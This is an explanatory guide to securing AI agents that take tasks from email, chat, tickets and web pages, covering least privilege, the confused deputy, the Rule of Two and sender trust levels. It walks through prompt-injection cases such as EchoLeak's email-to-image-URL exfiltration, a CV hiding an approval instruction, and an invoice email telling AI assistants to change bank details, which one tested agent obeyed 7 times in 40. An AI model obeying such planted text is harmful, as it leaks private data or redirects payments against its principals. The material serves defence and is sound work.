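# Setting permissions and trust levels for AI agents that take tasks from email, chat, web pages and tickets

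## Why permissions matter when an agent reads messages from strangers

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. Organisations connect agents to mailboxes, chat channels, ticket queues and the web, and let them act on what arrives there by looking up a customer, changing a record or sending a reply. Setting permissions for an agent means deciding whose requests it may act on and which operations, data and recipients it can reach. Most of the ideas come from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s. They matter again because a language model cannot reliably tell an order from text that only looks like one.

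### Tool calls and the single stream of text

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The program around the model sends it a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available operations. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with arguments, in this case a mailbox search for the name of the event. Ordinary code runs the search with whatever login the organisation gave it and appends the results to the text. The model receives the longer text and writes its next call, perhaps to open one of the messages. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

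Only the code surrounding the model has direct access to the mailbox, and it can block the model's requests, so an organisation can enforce limits outside the model. But every message that a search returns is added to the same text as the model's instructions.

A model processes this text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and all it does is predict the next one. Developers put markers between the instructions and the retrieved material, but the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them (a later section covers how much more likely). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem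 with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately so that it can never be executed, but a language model has no separate channel for untrusted text.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content the agent reads, to make the agent do something its principal did not ask for. A principal is a person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a form of social engineering by someone other than the user or the AI. The attacker does not need an account or access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

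Developers can't forbid a model to follow every instruction it comes across while working, because agents need some of those instructions. A tool's description is an instruction about how to use it, and an agent summarising one software issue may rightly go on to read a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that whether a new instruction is an injection or a sensible change of plan depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task. Today's agents have poor information about where instructions come from. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection the way parameterised queries solved SQL injection. OpenAI is more hopeful about layered defences, but it also warns that its safety advice may not prevent every attack.

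### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If some injections will get through, the damage depends on what the agent can do. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. It goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and attackers played little part in their reasoning.

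Agents make the rule harder to follow. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. The permissions an agent needs become clear only when the task arrives. In one example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary instead, the agent needs different permissions.

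The easy option is to give the agent all of its user's access. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that the program has these rights whenever it runs and can use them without specifying which right it is relying on or for whom. This is convenient because the agent never lacks permission for something the user could do by hand. But it also means that instructions in a stranger's email can lead the agent to use any of those rights.

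*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

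Nothing in that chain malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, but it couldn't indicate which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that a party with less authority tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning the whole directory would block legitimate uses. When Hardy last counted, the conditions for opening a file took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down.

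Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and carries the right to use it. UT Austin's lecture slides on the same story, *The Confused Deputy*, show a version for modern systems, in which a small launcher program with limited rights of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler never has to look up a file by name, and a user who cannot open the billing file cannot pass it to the compiler.

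An agent that reads mail for an employee is in the compiler's position, but is harder to secure. The compiler's code was fixed, so engineers could study each place where it wrote a file, but a model works out its next action from whatever text it has just read. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

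### EchoLeak: one email, internal data, a way out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's own documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the employee only had to use Copilot in the normal way, without opening the email or following a link. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

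The researchers worded the email as if it were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, which got it past the classifier Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. They also made it long and covered many ordinary office topics, so that Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about something else. Keeping outside mail out of answers that draw on internal material would have stopped the attack at this step. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends this separation and mentions reports that Microsoft's patches added options of this kind. However, the separation also makes Copilot miss relevant outside messages.

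Copilot had ambient authority, meaning it could search whatever its user could read, including the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. The hidden instructions directed it to the most sensitive material in its working text. Ravia treats this as a breach of least privilege, because a message from outside the organisation should have no control over data from inside it. Barring Copilot from reading internal data in any run that had already taken in a stranger's text would have prevented the loss. Narrowing the search to files relevant to the question would only have reduced it, because an employee who asks about a confidential project legitimately brings that project's files into the text.

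Copilot had no tool for sending email. Instead, its answer contained an image whose web address included the stolen data, and the employee's browser automatically requested that image when it displayed the answer. Microsoft had two defences against this. One removed external links from answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. The other let the browser load images only from approved sites, but those included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. A rule against answers loading anything from outside the organisation, whether directly or through another service, would have stopped the data from leaving. A list of an agent's outgoing channels therefore has to include anything its answers cause other software to fetch, as well as its "send" tools.

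Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, though both scores are for an attack that needs no privileges and no action by the victim.

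EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft reported no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, which is fair in the sense that the attack worked on a widely used product, but misleading if it suggests that data was stolen. The general pattern was not new. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with a malicious message, reached private data and ended with a link, but the user had to click the link. The software developer Simon Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. He calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The Rule of Two, which the next section explains, builds on the same idea.

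As far as the discoverers knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack, which is the most worrying detail for an organisation that buys its agents. It was up to Microsoft to build all the limits described above.

Researchers have kept finding the same path. In ShadowLeak, also in 2025, a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to search a connected Gmail inbox and send the results to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's own network monitoring could have shown nothing, because the request left from the provider's servers. In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click chains against Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs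 details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the routes out were an image address, a link in a saved file and code, and a documented block on outbound traffic failed. Microsoft had closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes their conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, so it has some interest in saying so. Still, the discovery of three new routes in the same product a year later suggests that closing them one by one is slow while the agent still handles strangers' text and internal data in the same run.

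Criminals are also trying this approach. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the bait for human readers. This finding doesn't show whether any of the attempts succeeded.

### Who may ask, and what the agent may do

An organisation that deploys an agent has two questions to answer, and it is easy to answer one and believe that both are settled.

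Text that could start or change a task reaches the agent through task sources, such as an inbox, a chat channel, a web page or a ticket queue. The organisation gives each source a trust level, a rank that determines which requests from it the agent may act on. For example, the agent might be allowed to start a refund when a manager asks for one in chat, but only to quote from a web page and never follow instructions on it.

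An agent's permission boundary is the set of operations, data and recipients open to it, no matter who asks. Code outside the model enforces this boundary. If the boundary contains no operation for deleting accounts, no message can make the agent delete one.

Trust levels are not enough on their own, because a trusted sender can pass on untrusted text. For example, an employee might receive a message that looks like routine advice about office procedures, as the EchoLeak email did, and forward it to the agent to summarize. The employee is genuine and the request is reasonable, but a stranger wrote most of the text. Tickets can carry untrusted text too. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a malicious ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work, that led the coding agent Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's machine. The attack required the developer to have turned off human approval of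 the agent's actions, which people do because approving everything is tedious.

A permission boundary alone fails because the agent, like Hardy's compiler, can misuse the rights it properly has. David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. Even if the system had no access to email, files or the web, the candidate would still get the interview. Taking away its right to score applications would stop the attack but make the system useless to the recruiters.

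David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading mail from the public would then have only the tools that the organisation would give the public. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent much useful work, since answering a customer's email often means opening records that the customer could not open directly. Much of the practical difficulty lies in allowing such exceptions without letting the sender steer them.

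Permissions also matter because an agent can cause harm without an attacker. The same request can produce different actions on different runs, and people seldom specify a task completely, so the agent fills the gaps itself. An agent told to tidy up duplicate customer records may merge two people who share a name. One told to "take whatever action is needed" on an inbox, the kind of broad instruction OpenAI advises against, may cancel an order when the customer only asked about the returns policy. Trust levels don't prevent these mistakes, because the request came from a trusted person. The permission boundary limits the damage, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's original argument for least privilege.

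The organisation first lists everything the agent reads, can access and can change. It then gives each task source a trust level, taking into account how reliably models follow such a ranking. Next, it turns the agent's business role into specific rights, enforces them at the databases, documents and mailboxes themselves, and narrows them as a task takes in less trusted text. Finally, it addresses the cases that fixed rules leave open and tests whether the boundaries hold.

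## Listing what the agent reads, reaches and can change

The work begins with a list, because an organisation cannot rank a channel or close an exit that nobody has written down. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended the same order in interim advice from August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to work out what could go wrong with an agent's prompts, tools, networks and reachable services, and to use the results to choose further controls.

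### Making the list

1. List every task source and who can put text there. What counts is who could write, even if they rarely do. Forwarded messages, attachments, search results and notes the agent saved on an earlier run all belong here.
2. List every data store the agent's login can open, including those no task needs. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could search everything its user could read.
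3. List every way out. This means each operation that sends or changes something, and everything that other software fetches because of what the agent wrote.
4. Name an owner for each entry: a person who can explain why the agent has it and can take it away.

Step 3 needs the most care, because a web address can carry data out, as the image address did in EchoLeak. OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that sites commonly log the full addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. A link preview makes the same kind of request. The security firm PromptArmor points out that Slack, Telegram and similar apps can fetch a preview as soon as a message with a link appears, so data can leave without a click. Data may therefore reach any server on the internet even from a channel that only staff can read. Apps that post to Slack can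 turn off previews for their own messages, as Willison noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024).

A list of approved sites is an incomplete fix because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. This prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the address but doesn't protect against harmful instructions on the page. Prusty (2026) writes in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* that the AI features at Asana, which makes work-management software, have no general operation for requesting arbitrary addresses. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found that missing limits on outbound traffic were one of four recurring failures in the agents it assessed over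 six months.

As for owners, the NCSC wants organisations to make a person accountable for an agent's access and safeguards before they connect it to real systems, the news site DIGIT reports. Some entries also depend on people outside the organisation. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides up the work of securing agents. Model developers work on defences against prompt injection and anticipate how others will deploy their models. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, isolate it, restrict its access, monitor it and keep logs. Toolmakers, users and the operators of sites the agent visits also have responsibilities.

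This division suits the Forum's members because it leaves much of the work of enforcing limits to their customers, but it also reflects what each side is able to do. A model developer doesn't know which of a retailer's systems can issue refunds. Vendors have usually fixed leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't protect people who combine tools themselves, as Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Customers also depend on vendors, since only Microsoft could close the routes that EchoLeak used. Where only a vendor can change a setting, the list should name both the vendor and the employee who deals with that vendor.

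### A retailer's support agent

In this invented example, an online retailer's support agent handles 600 messages a day, and about 60 of them end in a refund. Before anyone restricts the agent, the list of what it reads, reaches and can change looks like this.

| Entry | What the agent does | Who can write there or receive from it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | Reads | Anyone who has the address can write | Head of support |
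| Portal tickets | Reads | Anyone with a customer account can write | Portal manager |
| Staff chat | Reads | Staff can write, and can paste in strangers' text | Head of support |
| Supplier web pages | Requests and reads | Suppliers, or anyone who breaks into their sites, can write; their servers receive the requested address | Head of purchasing |
| Order records | Looks up | Customers write some fields, such as delivery notes | Operations manager |
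| Customer records | Looks up | Customers write their own names and addresses | Data protection officer |
| Replies | Sends | The recipient, and any server from which the recipient's mail program loads images | Head of support |
| Refunds | Issues | The holder of the payment card | Finance manager |
| Staff channel | Posts | Everyone in the channel, and any server the chat app contacts for a preview | IT manager |

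Several entries have more than one role. When the agent requests a supplier's page, it reads the page's text and also sends out an address. An attacker can use order records, which look like internal data, by typing an instruction into the delivery notes and waiting for the agent to open the order.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison proposed the lethal trifecta (private data, hostile text and a way to send data out) in June 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. It concerns three properties:

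- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a payment. Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties within a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. A new session starts with an empty working text. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

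Meta's main additions are "sensitive systems" in B and "change state" in C. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses other harms. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's wider version in *New prompt injection papers* because it includes these harms.

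Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells it to gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. The bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Meta gives three repairs:

- BC: the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its working text.
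- AC: the bot has no sensitive data or systems, perhaps because it runs in a test environment, so the injection has no meaningful effect.
- AB: the bot sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The bot still sends mail in the AB repair, so Meta has narrowed C without removing it. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, makes the same point about another Meta example, a travel assistant that may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources. Narrowing a property leaves the agent more useful than removing it would, but the protection is then only as good as the list of recipients or addresses.

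An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts as AC, browsing the internet without access to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch, gaining access to internal systems and losing the ability to communicate. Any injection it picked up on the web is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Restoring communication in the same session would combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out, so going back requires a new session. Meta mentions disabling only communication, but C also includes changing state, so the switch has to block changes to records too.

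### Pairing sources with sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes another way to read such a list, called source-sink analysis, from traditional security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An attack needs both, so the organisation pairs each source with each sink and works out the worst harm that text from that source could cause through that sink.

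The retailer has four task sources and four sinks (replies, refunds, staff posts and web requests), which make sixteen pairs. The plainest is email with refunds, where a customer can falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. An email could also lead the agent to reveal someone else's order in a reply. A tampered supplier page could lead the agent to announce a false product recall in the staff channel, and warehouse staff might stop shipping the product. Sources that aren't hostile can cause problems too. A teaching slide from UT Austin includes accidents and stale files, and an out-of-date supplier page could also produce a false announcement.

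The Rule of Two gives one result for the whole agent, while the pairs show where to put limits. OpenAI recommends putting the same controls on an agent as on a person in the same job. Its example is a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to mislead or threaten the worker, so ordinary software caps what each customer can receive. A cap on refunds applies at the sink, so it works no matter how an attacker words the message.

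### Removing a property, supervising the agent or splitting it

The retailer's agent reads untrusted input (A) in email, tickets and supplier pages, has access to sensitive data (B) in order and customer records, and can change things or communicate externally (C) through replies, refunds and posts. Under the Rule of Two, it cannot run unsupervised as it stands because it has all three properties.

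The retailer could remove a property, but each removal would take away much of what it wanted the agent to do. Without A, the agent would take requests only from staff chat, and an employee would have to reword each customer's question instead of pasting it in. Without B, it could explain the returns policy but couldn't find a parcel. Without C, it could only draft answers for staff to send. Some products have a setting that partly removes C. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, although injected text can still make an answer wrong, as Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI Help*. A misleading draft could likewise fool the employee who sends it.

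Supervision lets the agent keep every function but takes staff time. If each check takes a minute, approving 60 refunds a day takes an hour, and approving 600 replies a day takes another ten. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that people may click through approvals without reading them.

A split agent is cheaper to run. One part reads strangers' text but cannot act, and another acts without seeing that text. Whether this works depends on what passes between the parts, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) showed with a team of five agents that processed supplier invoices. One agent read email, and others checked, approved and paid invoices, under a coordinator that could change suppliers' bank details. Each agent followed the Rule of Two on its own, but the team broke it because the email agent passed text to the invoice agent, which passed it to the coordinator.

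Alhindi tested the team with an email from a supplier's usual address, containing a genuine invoice and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, ordinary code that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs no part of the note reached any agent. The experiment used one attack email and one older model, gpt-4o-mini, so 7 in 40 is a poor guide to how often other agents would follow such a note. The parser's result depends much less on the choice of model, because no model was given the note.

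Alhindi's check suits teams whose agents, tools and links stay the same while they run, but not teams that create new agents as they work. It marks the agents that untrusted text can reach and the agents that private data can reach, then flags any agent in both groups that can change something. The check counts shared storage as a path. In the invoice team, email text could also reach the payment agent through a log that several agents wrote to and read. If the retailer split its agent in two but let both halves use the same ticket notes, the notes would reconnect them.

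A customer's complaint has no fixed fields for a parser to extract, so a model has to read it. *L3M* (2026) describes a "quarantined reader" for such cases. A program gives an untrusted page to a fresh agent with no access to files or the network, asks it one question, and accepts only one of three words as the answer. This limits the page's influence over the agent that acts to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, as long as the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a less strict version, in which one agent explores untrusted material and sends bounded hints to another that acts.

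The retailer's reader could return only an order number and one word from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "delivery". Hidden instructions in the email would then never reach the agent that issues refunds. A dishonest customer can still trigger the word "refund" by asking for one, so code must check the order before any money moves. The same method works for supplier pages if the retailer needs only a delivery date. It works badly for replies, where a useful answer depends on the details of the customer's message. For replies, it is better to narrow B and C together, so that the agent opens only the sender's own records, answers only to the address on that account, and leaves other cases to staff.

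### Objections to the rule

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", including A (untrusted input) with C (the power to change state). Willison objected that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

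In reply, Ayzenberg saves the rule by interpreting B broadly. Refunds need access to the payment system, so an agent that reads strangers' email and issues refunds has all three properties even if it never opens a customer record. An organisation that takes B to mean only "private data" will wrongly conclude that the agent has two. Under the broad interpretation, the rule is close to a simpler one, that an agent exposed to strangers should do nothing important unsupervised. The organisation still has to decide which systems are important.

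Another objection is that Email-Bot's untrusted spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox, and mbgsec calls telling them apart "the BIG problem". Sorting by sender helps (the next section covers how to rank senders), but Alhindi's attack email came from a supplier's usual address. The retailer's inbox counts as both A and B, because customers write about their addresses, purchases and complaints. An agent that can search all of it therefore has two properties before it opens a database. Limiting each session to one customer's conversation removes most of this problem, because the agent then sees only private mail that belongs to the person writing.

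mbgsec also wonders whether C includes the agent's own stored notes. It should. An agent could save an injected instruction in one session and follow it in a later one that contains no new text from strangers, and each session could pass the test separately. Saved notes therefore belong on the list as both a task source and a way out.

The word "externally" in C can also mislead. Prusty defends against any side effect, including an instruction that quietly renames every project in a workspace or sends sensitive content to the wrong internal channel. Meta's "change state" arguably covers both, but an organisation looking only for outside recipients will overlook them. If the retailer's agent posts a customer's medical reason for returning a product where the whole warehouse can read it, it harms the customer's privacy even though nothing has left the company.

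Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule aims to prevent the most severe consequences of prompt injection. It does not cover excessive privileges, lesser harms such as false information in an answer, or mistakes an agent makes without being attacked, such as refunding the wrong order. Meta also warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

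## Assigning trust levels to senders, chat users, web pages and tickets

The retailer's list shows who can write to its agent, but not whose requests count. "Trust" covers three separate questions, and an organisation should ask all of them about every task source:

- May it start a task?
- May it change a task that is already running, for example by adding a recipient?
- May the agent take its statements as fact?

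A source often warrants different levels of trust for its instructions and its facts. A delivery company's tracking page is good evidence of where a parcel is, but nobody should be able to start a refund by writing on that page. A support manager can be authorised to order the refund and still be wrong about where the parcel is. Google's principles for agents, which Chuvakin (2025) summarises in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, require an agent to tell authorised instructions from other inputs. That requirement covers starting and changing tasks, but facts must be assessed separately, because a false statement, such as a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived, can steer an agent without containing any instruction.

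What an organisation can verify about an author depends on the channel.

### Email

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, but three checks help detect forgeries. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @, publish a list of servers that may send its mail. SPF checks a return address that mail servers exchange, which can differ from the "From" line. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature from a domain, which can also differ from the one in the "From" line. The third check is DMARC. Its current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets a message pass only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

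A DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the message to use the domain. It doesn't identify the person who wrote it. If a message from a large free email provider passes, the provider's servers sent it, but the retailer is relying on the provider's login checks and the customer's password to keep anyone else from sending it in the customer's name. DMARC also doesn't check the display name, the name that mail programs show beside the address. Nor does it block lookalike domains, so an attacker who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's can pass. The retailer's code should therefore compare the full address with the one on file.

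The checks also don't show that the text is true. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations* (Hansen, Siegel and colleagues, 2010) explains that a valid signature shows only that the signed content arrived unmodified, even when the signing domain is the one in the "From" line. The IETF standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, likewise separates the signer's identity from that of the supposed author.

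DMARC can pass forged mail and fail genuine mail. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation, so an attacker who controls one forgotten subdomain can send mail that passes as the main domain's. The domain's owner can prevent this by requiring an exact match, but the recipient can't. Forwarding usually breaks SPF for genuine mail, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list, although DKIM signatures generally survive. Mailing lists often replace the author's address with their own so that their messages pass, which means the "From" line no longer identifies the author.

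Herr and Levine say mail servers should not reject a message solely because it failed a domain's policy, so an agent's mailbox may well contain failed messages. If a domain publishes no policy, the result is "none". The code around the agent should read the result recorded by the organisation's own mail server and treat "none" the same as "fail".

### Chat

When an employee signs in to a chat workspace, the chat service attaches their account to each message they send, which identifies the sender better than email does. The usual mistake is to trust a message because of the channel it came through rather than the account that sent it.

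Slack lets companies share channels with each other. According to Slack's help pages, people from the other company can see what a bot posts in a shared channel, and can exchange messages with it if someone has added it to the channel. The type of invitation determines what else outsiders can do, which can include adding apps and adding more people from the organisations already present. An agent that takes requests from "anyone in the returns channel" could therefore start taking them from strangers without any change to its own settings. Direct messages can also come from outsiders, because Slack by default lets members accept direct-message invitations from people at other companies.

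A purple check mark beside a company's name means that Slack trusts the company's identity, according to Salesforce, which owns Slack. The mark does not give that company's employees authority over anyone else's agent. For each message, the code should look up the sender's account, the organisation it belongs to and whether it is a guest account, which gives an outsider limited access to the workspace. This lookup is worth testing in a real shared channel, because Slack's developer guide warns of "unexpected quirks" there.

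Bots need a different check because a bot with a genuine account may post text from anywhere. If a bot posts new customer reviews to a staff channel, the agent should trust them as it would any other text written by customers.

### Tickets

When a customer signs in to the retailer's portal and opens a ticket, the login identifies the account the text came from. Many ticket systems also turn incoming email into tickets. These can appear in the same queue under the same customer's name, but the email checks are the only evidence that the customer sent them. The system should record how each ticket arrived and keep the DMARC result for those that came by email.

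A ticket can also gain more authors over time. People copied in on the original email may reply, another department may add a note, and some systems attach any email that quotes the ticket number. If the agent bases the whole ticket's trust level on who opened it, a stranger's comment gets the same trust as the customer's, even if it asks for a replacement to go to a new address. The agent should assign a trust level to each comment separately, and only comments from the customer or responsible staff should be able to change the task.

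### Web pages

The padlock in a browser means that the connection is encrypted and the server has a valid certificate for the domain. This protects the page on its way to the agent, but doesn't establish who wrote it or whether the author is allowed to give the agent orders. A supplier's product page may contain public reviews, another company's adverts and text left by an intruder, all delivered over the same secure connection.

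No web page should be able to start or change a task. An organisation can still trust particular facts from particular pages, such as a supplier's delivery dates, if an error would do little harm. The same applies to answers from online services that the agent's tools call.

### A scale of five levels

Our invented retailer could use the following scale. "Matched email" means a message that passes DMARC and comes from the exact address on a customer's account.

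| Level | Source | May start | May change | Taken as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Settings | Written instructions approved by the head of support | Any listed task | Any task | Company policy and limits |
| 3: Staff | An employee's own message in staff chat | Listed tasks within that employee's job | Tasks within that job | What the employee has decided or checked |
| 2: Signed-in customer | The customer's own text in a portal ticket | Order lookups, refund requests and address changes for their own orders | Their own tasks | Their wishes and contact details |
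| 1: Matched email | The customer's own text in the email | Order lookups and refund requests for their own orders | Their own tasks, within the same limits | Their wishes |
| 0: Content | All other email, web pages, attachments and quoted text | Nothing | Nothing | Only listed facts from listed pages |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in where the results can go. A matched email can lead only to a reply to the address on file or a refund to the card used for the purchase, and code still checks the order first. Someone who gets a forged email past the checks gains little from either. Sending a parcel to a new address could be worth much more to a thief, so the customer has to sign in to request it.

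Strangers still get answers to general questions. The retailer's settings tell the agent to answer incoming mail, so the task starts at level 4, and the stranger's email only supplies the question. The agent answers from public help pages and opens no customer records. Strangers have little influence if the settings say "answer incoming mail using the help pages", but a vague instruction such as "do what incoming mail asks" would effectively give every stranger level 4 trust.

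The scale slows some customers down. Suppose 40 of the retailer's 600 daily messages come from addresses that match no account, and ten of those senders want to know about an order. The agent has to ask all ten to sign in, including any honest customer who wrote from a work address.

Code should assign the trust level from the channel's records, never from a claim in the message or the model's impression of it. The next section covers how well models keep to the scale.

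### Forwarded threads, attachments and retrieved documents

One item often contains text by several people. Four rules deal with this:

1. Split the item into parts by author. New text, quoted messages, attachments and documents found by a search are all separate parts.
2. Rank each part by its author, as far as the organisation can verify who that is. A part with no verified author gets level 0.
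3. Give the whole item the lowest rank among its parts.
4. If that rank is too low for the task, get the request or the facts again from a better source.

The person who sends an attachment may not have written it. A document in an internal folder may have come from outside the organization, as a job applicant's CV does. Quoted messages are the least reliable, because whoever forwards a thread can edit it. A quoted message in which a manager approves a refund therefore doesn't prove that the manager approved it.

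The whole input has to take the lowest trust level of any of its parts. The model reads the input as a single stream of text, so an instruction in an attachment can change how the model handles the trusted sentence above it.

In another invented case, Dana, who works in the retailer's support team, forwards an email thread to the agent with the note "please sort this out". In the thread, a customer asks for a refund on an order that never arrived. An attached PDF looks like a letter from the delivery company confirming the loss.

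Dana's note gets level 3, the staff level. The retailer's mail server makes employees sign in and lets them send only from their own addresses, so the retailer knows more about who sent the note than it would from DMARC alone. The customer's message gets level 0 because the customer's address in the forwarded copy is just text inside Dana's email. The PDF also gets level 0 because nobody has verified who wrote it. The whole email is therefore level 0, and the agent may not issue the refund.

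Although Dana is genuine and wants the agent to help, "sort this out" doesn't specify a task, so the actual request comes from the unverified parts of the thread. Dana could instead ask the agent in staff chat to refund the order, and include the order number. Dana would have written that whole message, and the agent wouldn't need to read the thread. Alternatively, the retailer's code could find the customer's original email in the support mailbox. If that email passed DMARC and matches the account, it is level 1, which is enough to request a refund. The code would then look up the parcel directly with the delivery company and ignore the PDF.

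These rules put most long threads at level 0, and staff will soon ask for an exception for anything a colleague forwards. The retailer should refuse, because the exception would give a stranger's text an employee's trust level. It can recover some of the lost convenience by keeping the parts of a thread separate during the task and labeling each with its own level, as a later section explains.

Meta proposes a stricter use of authorship for an imaginary coding agent that can read and change its company's internal systems. It would filter everything the agent reads by "author-lineage", and people would review anything the filter wrongly blocked. Meta describes the idea in one line and doesn't explain how to build it. It probably means that the system would record everyone who wrote or edited a piece of data, and withhold it from the agent if any of them is untrusted. The retailer's rules let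 the agent read low-ranked text but not obey it, while Meta's filter would keep that text from the model altogether.

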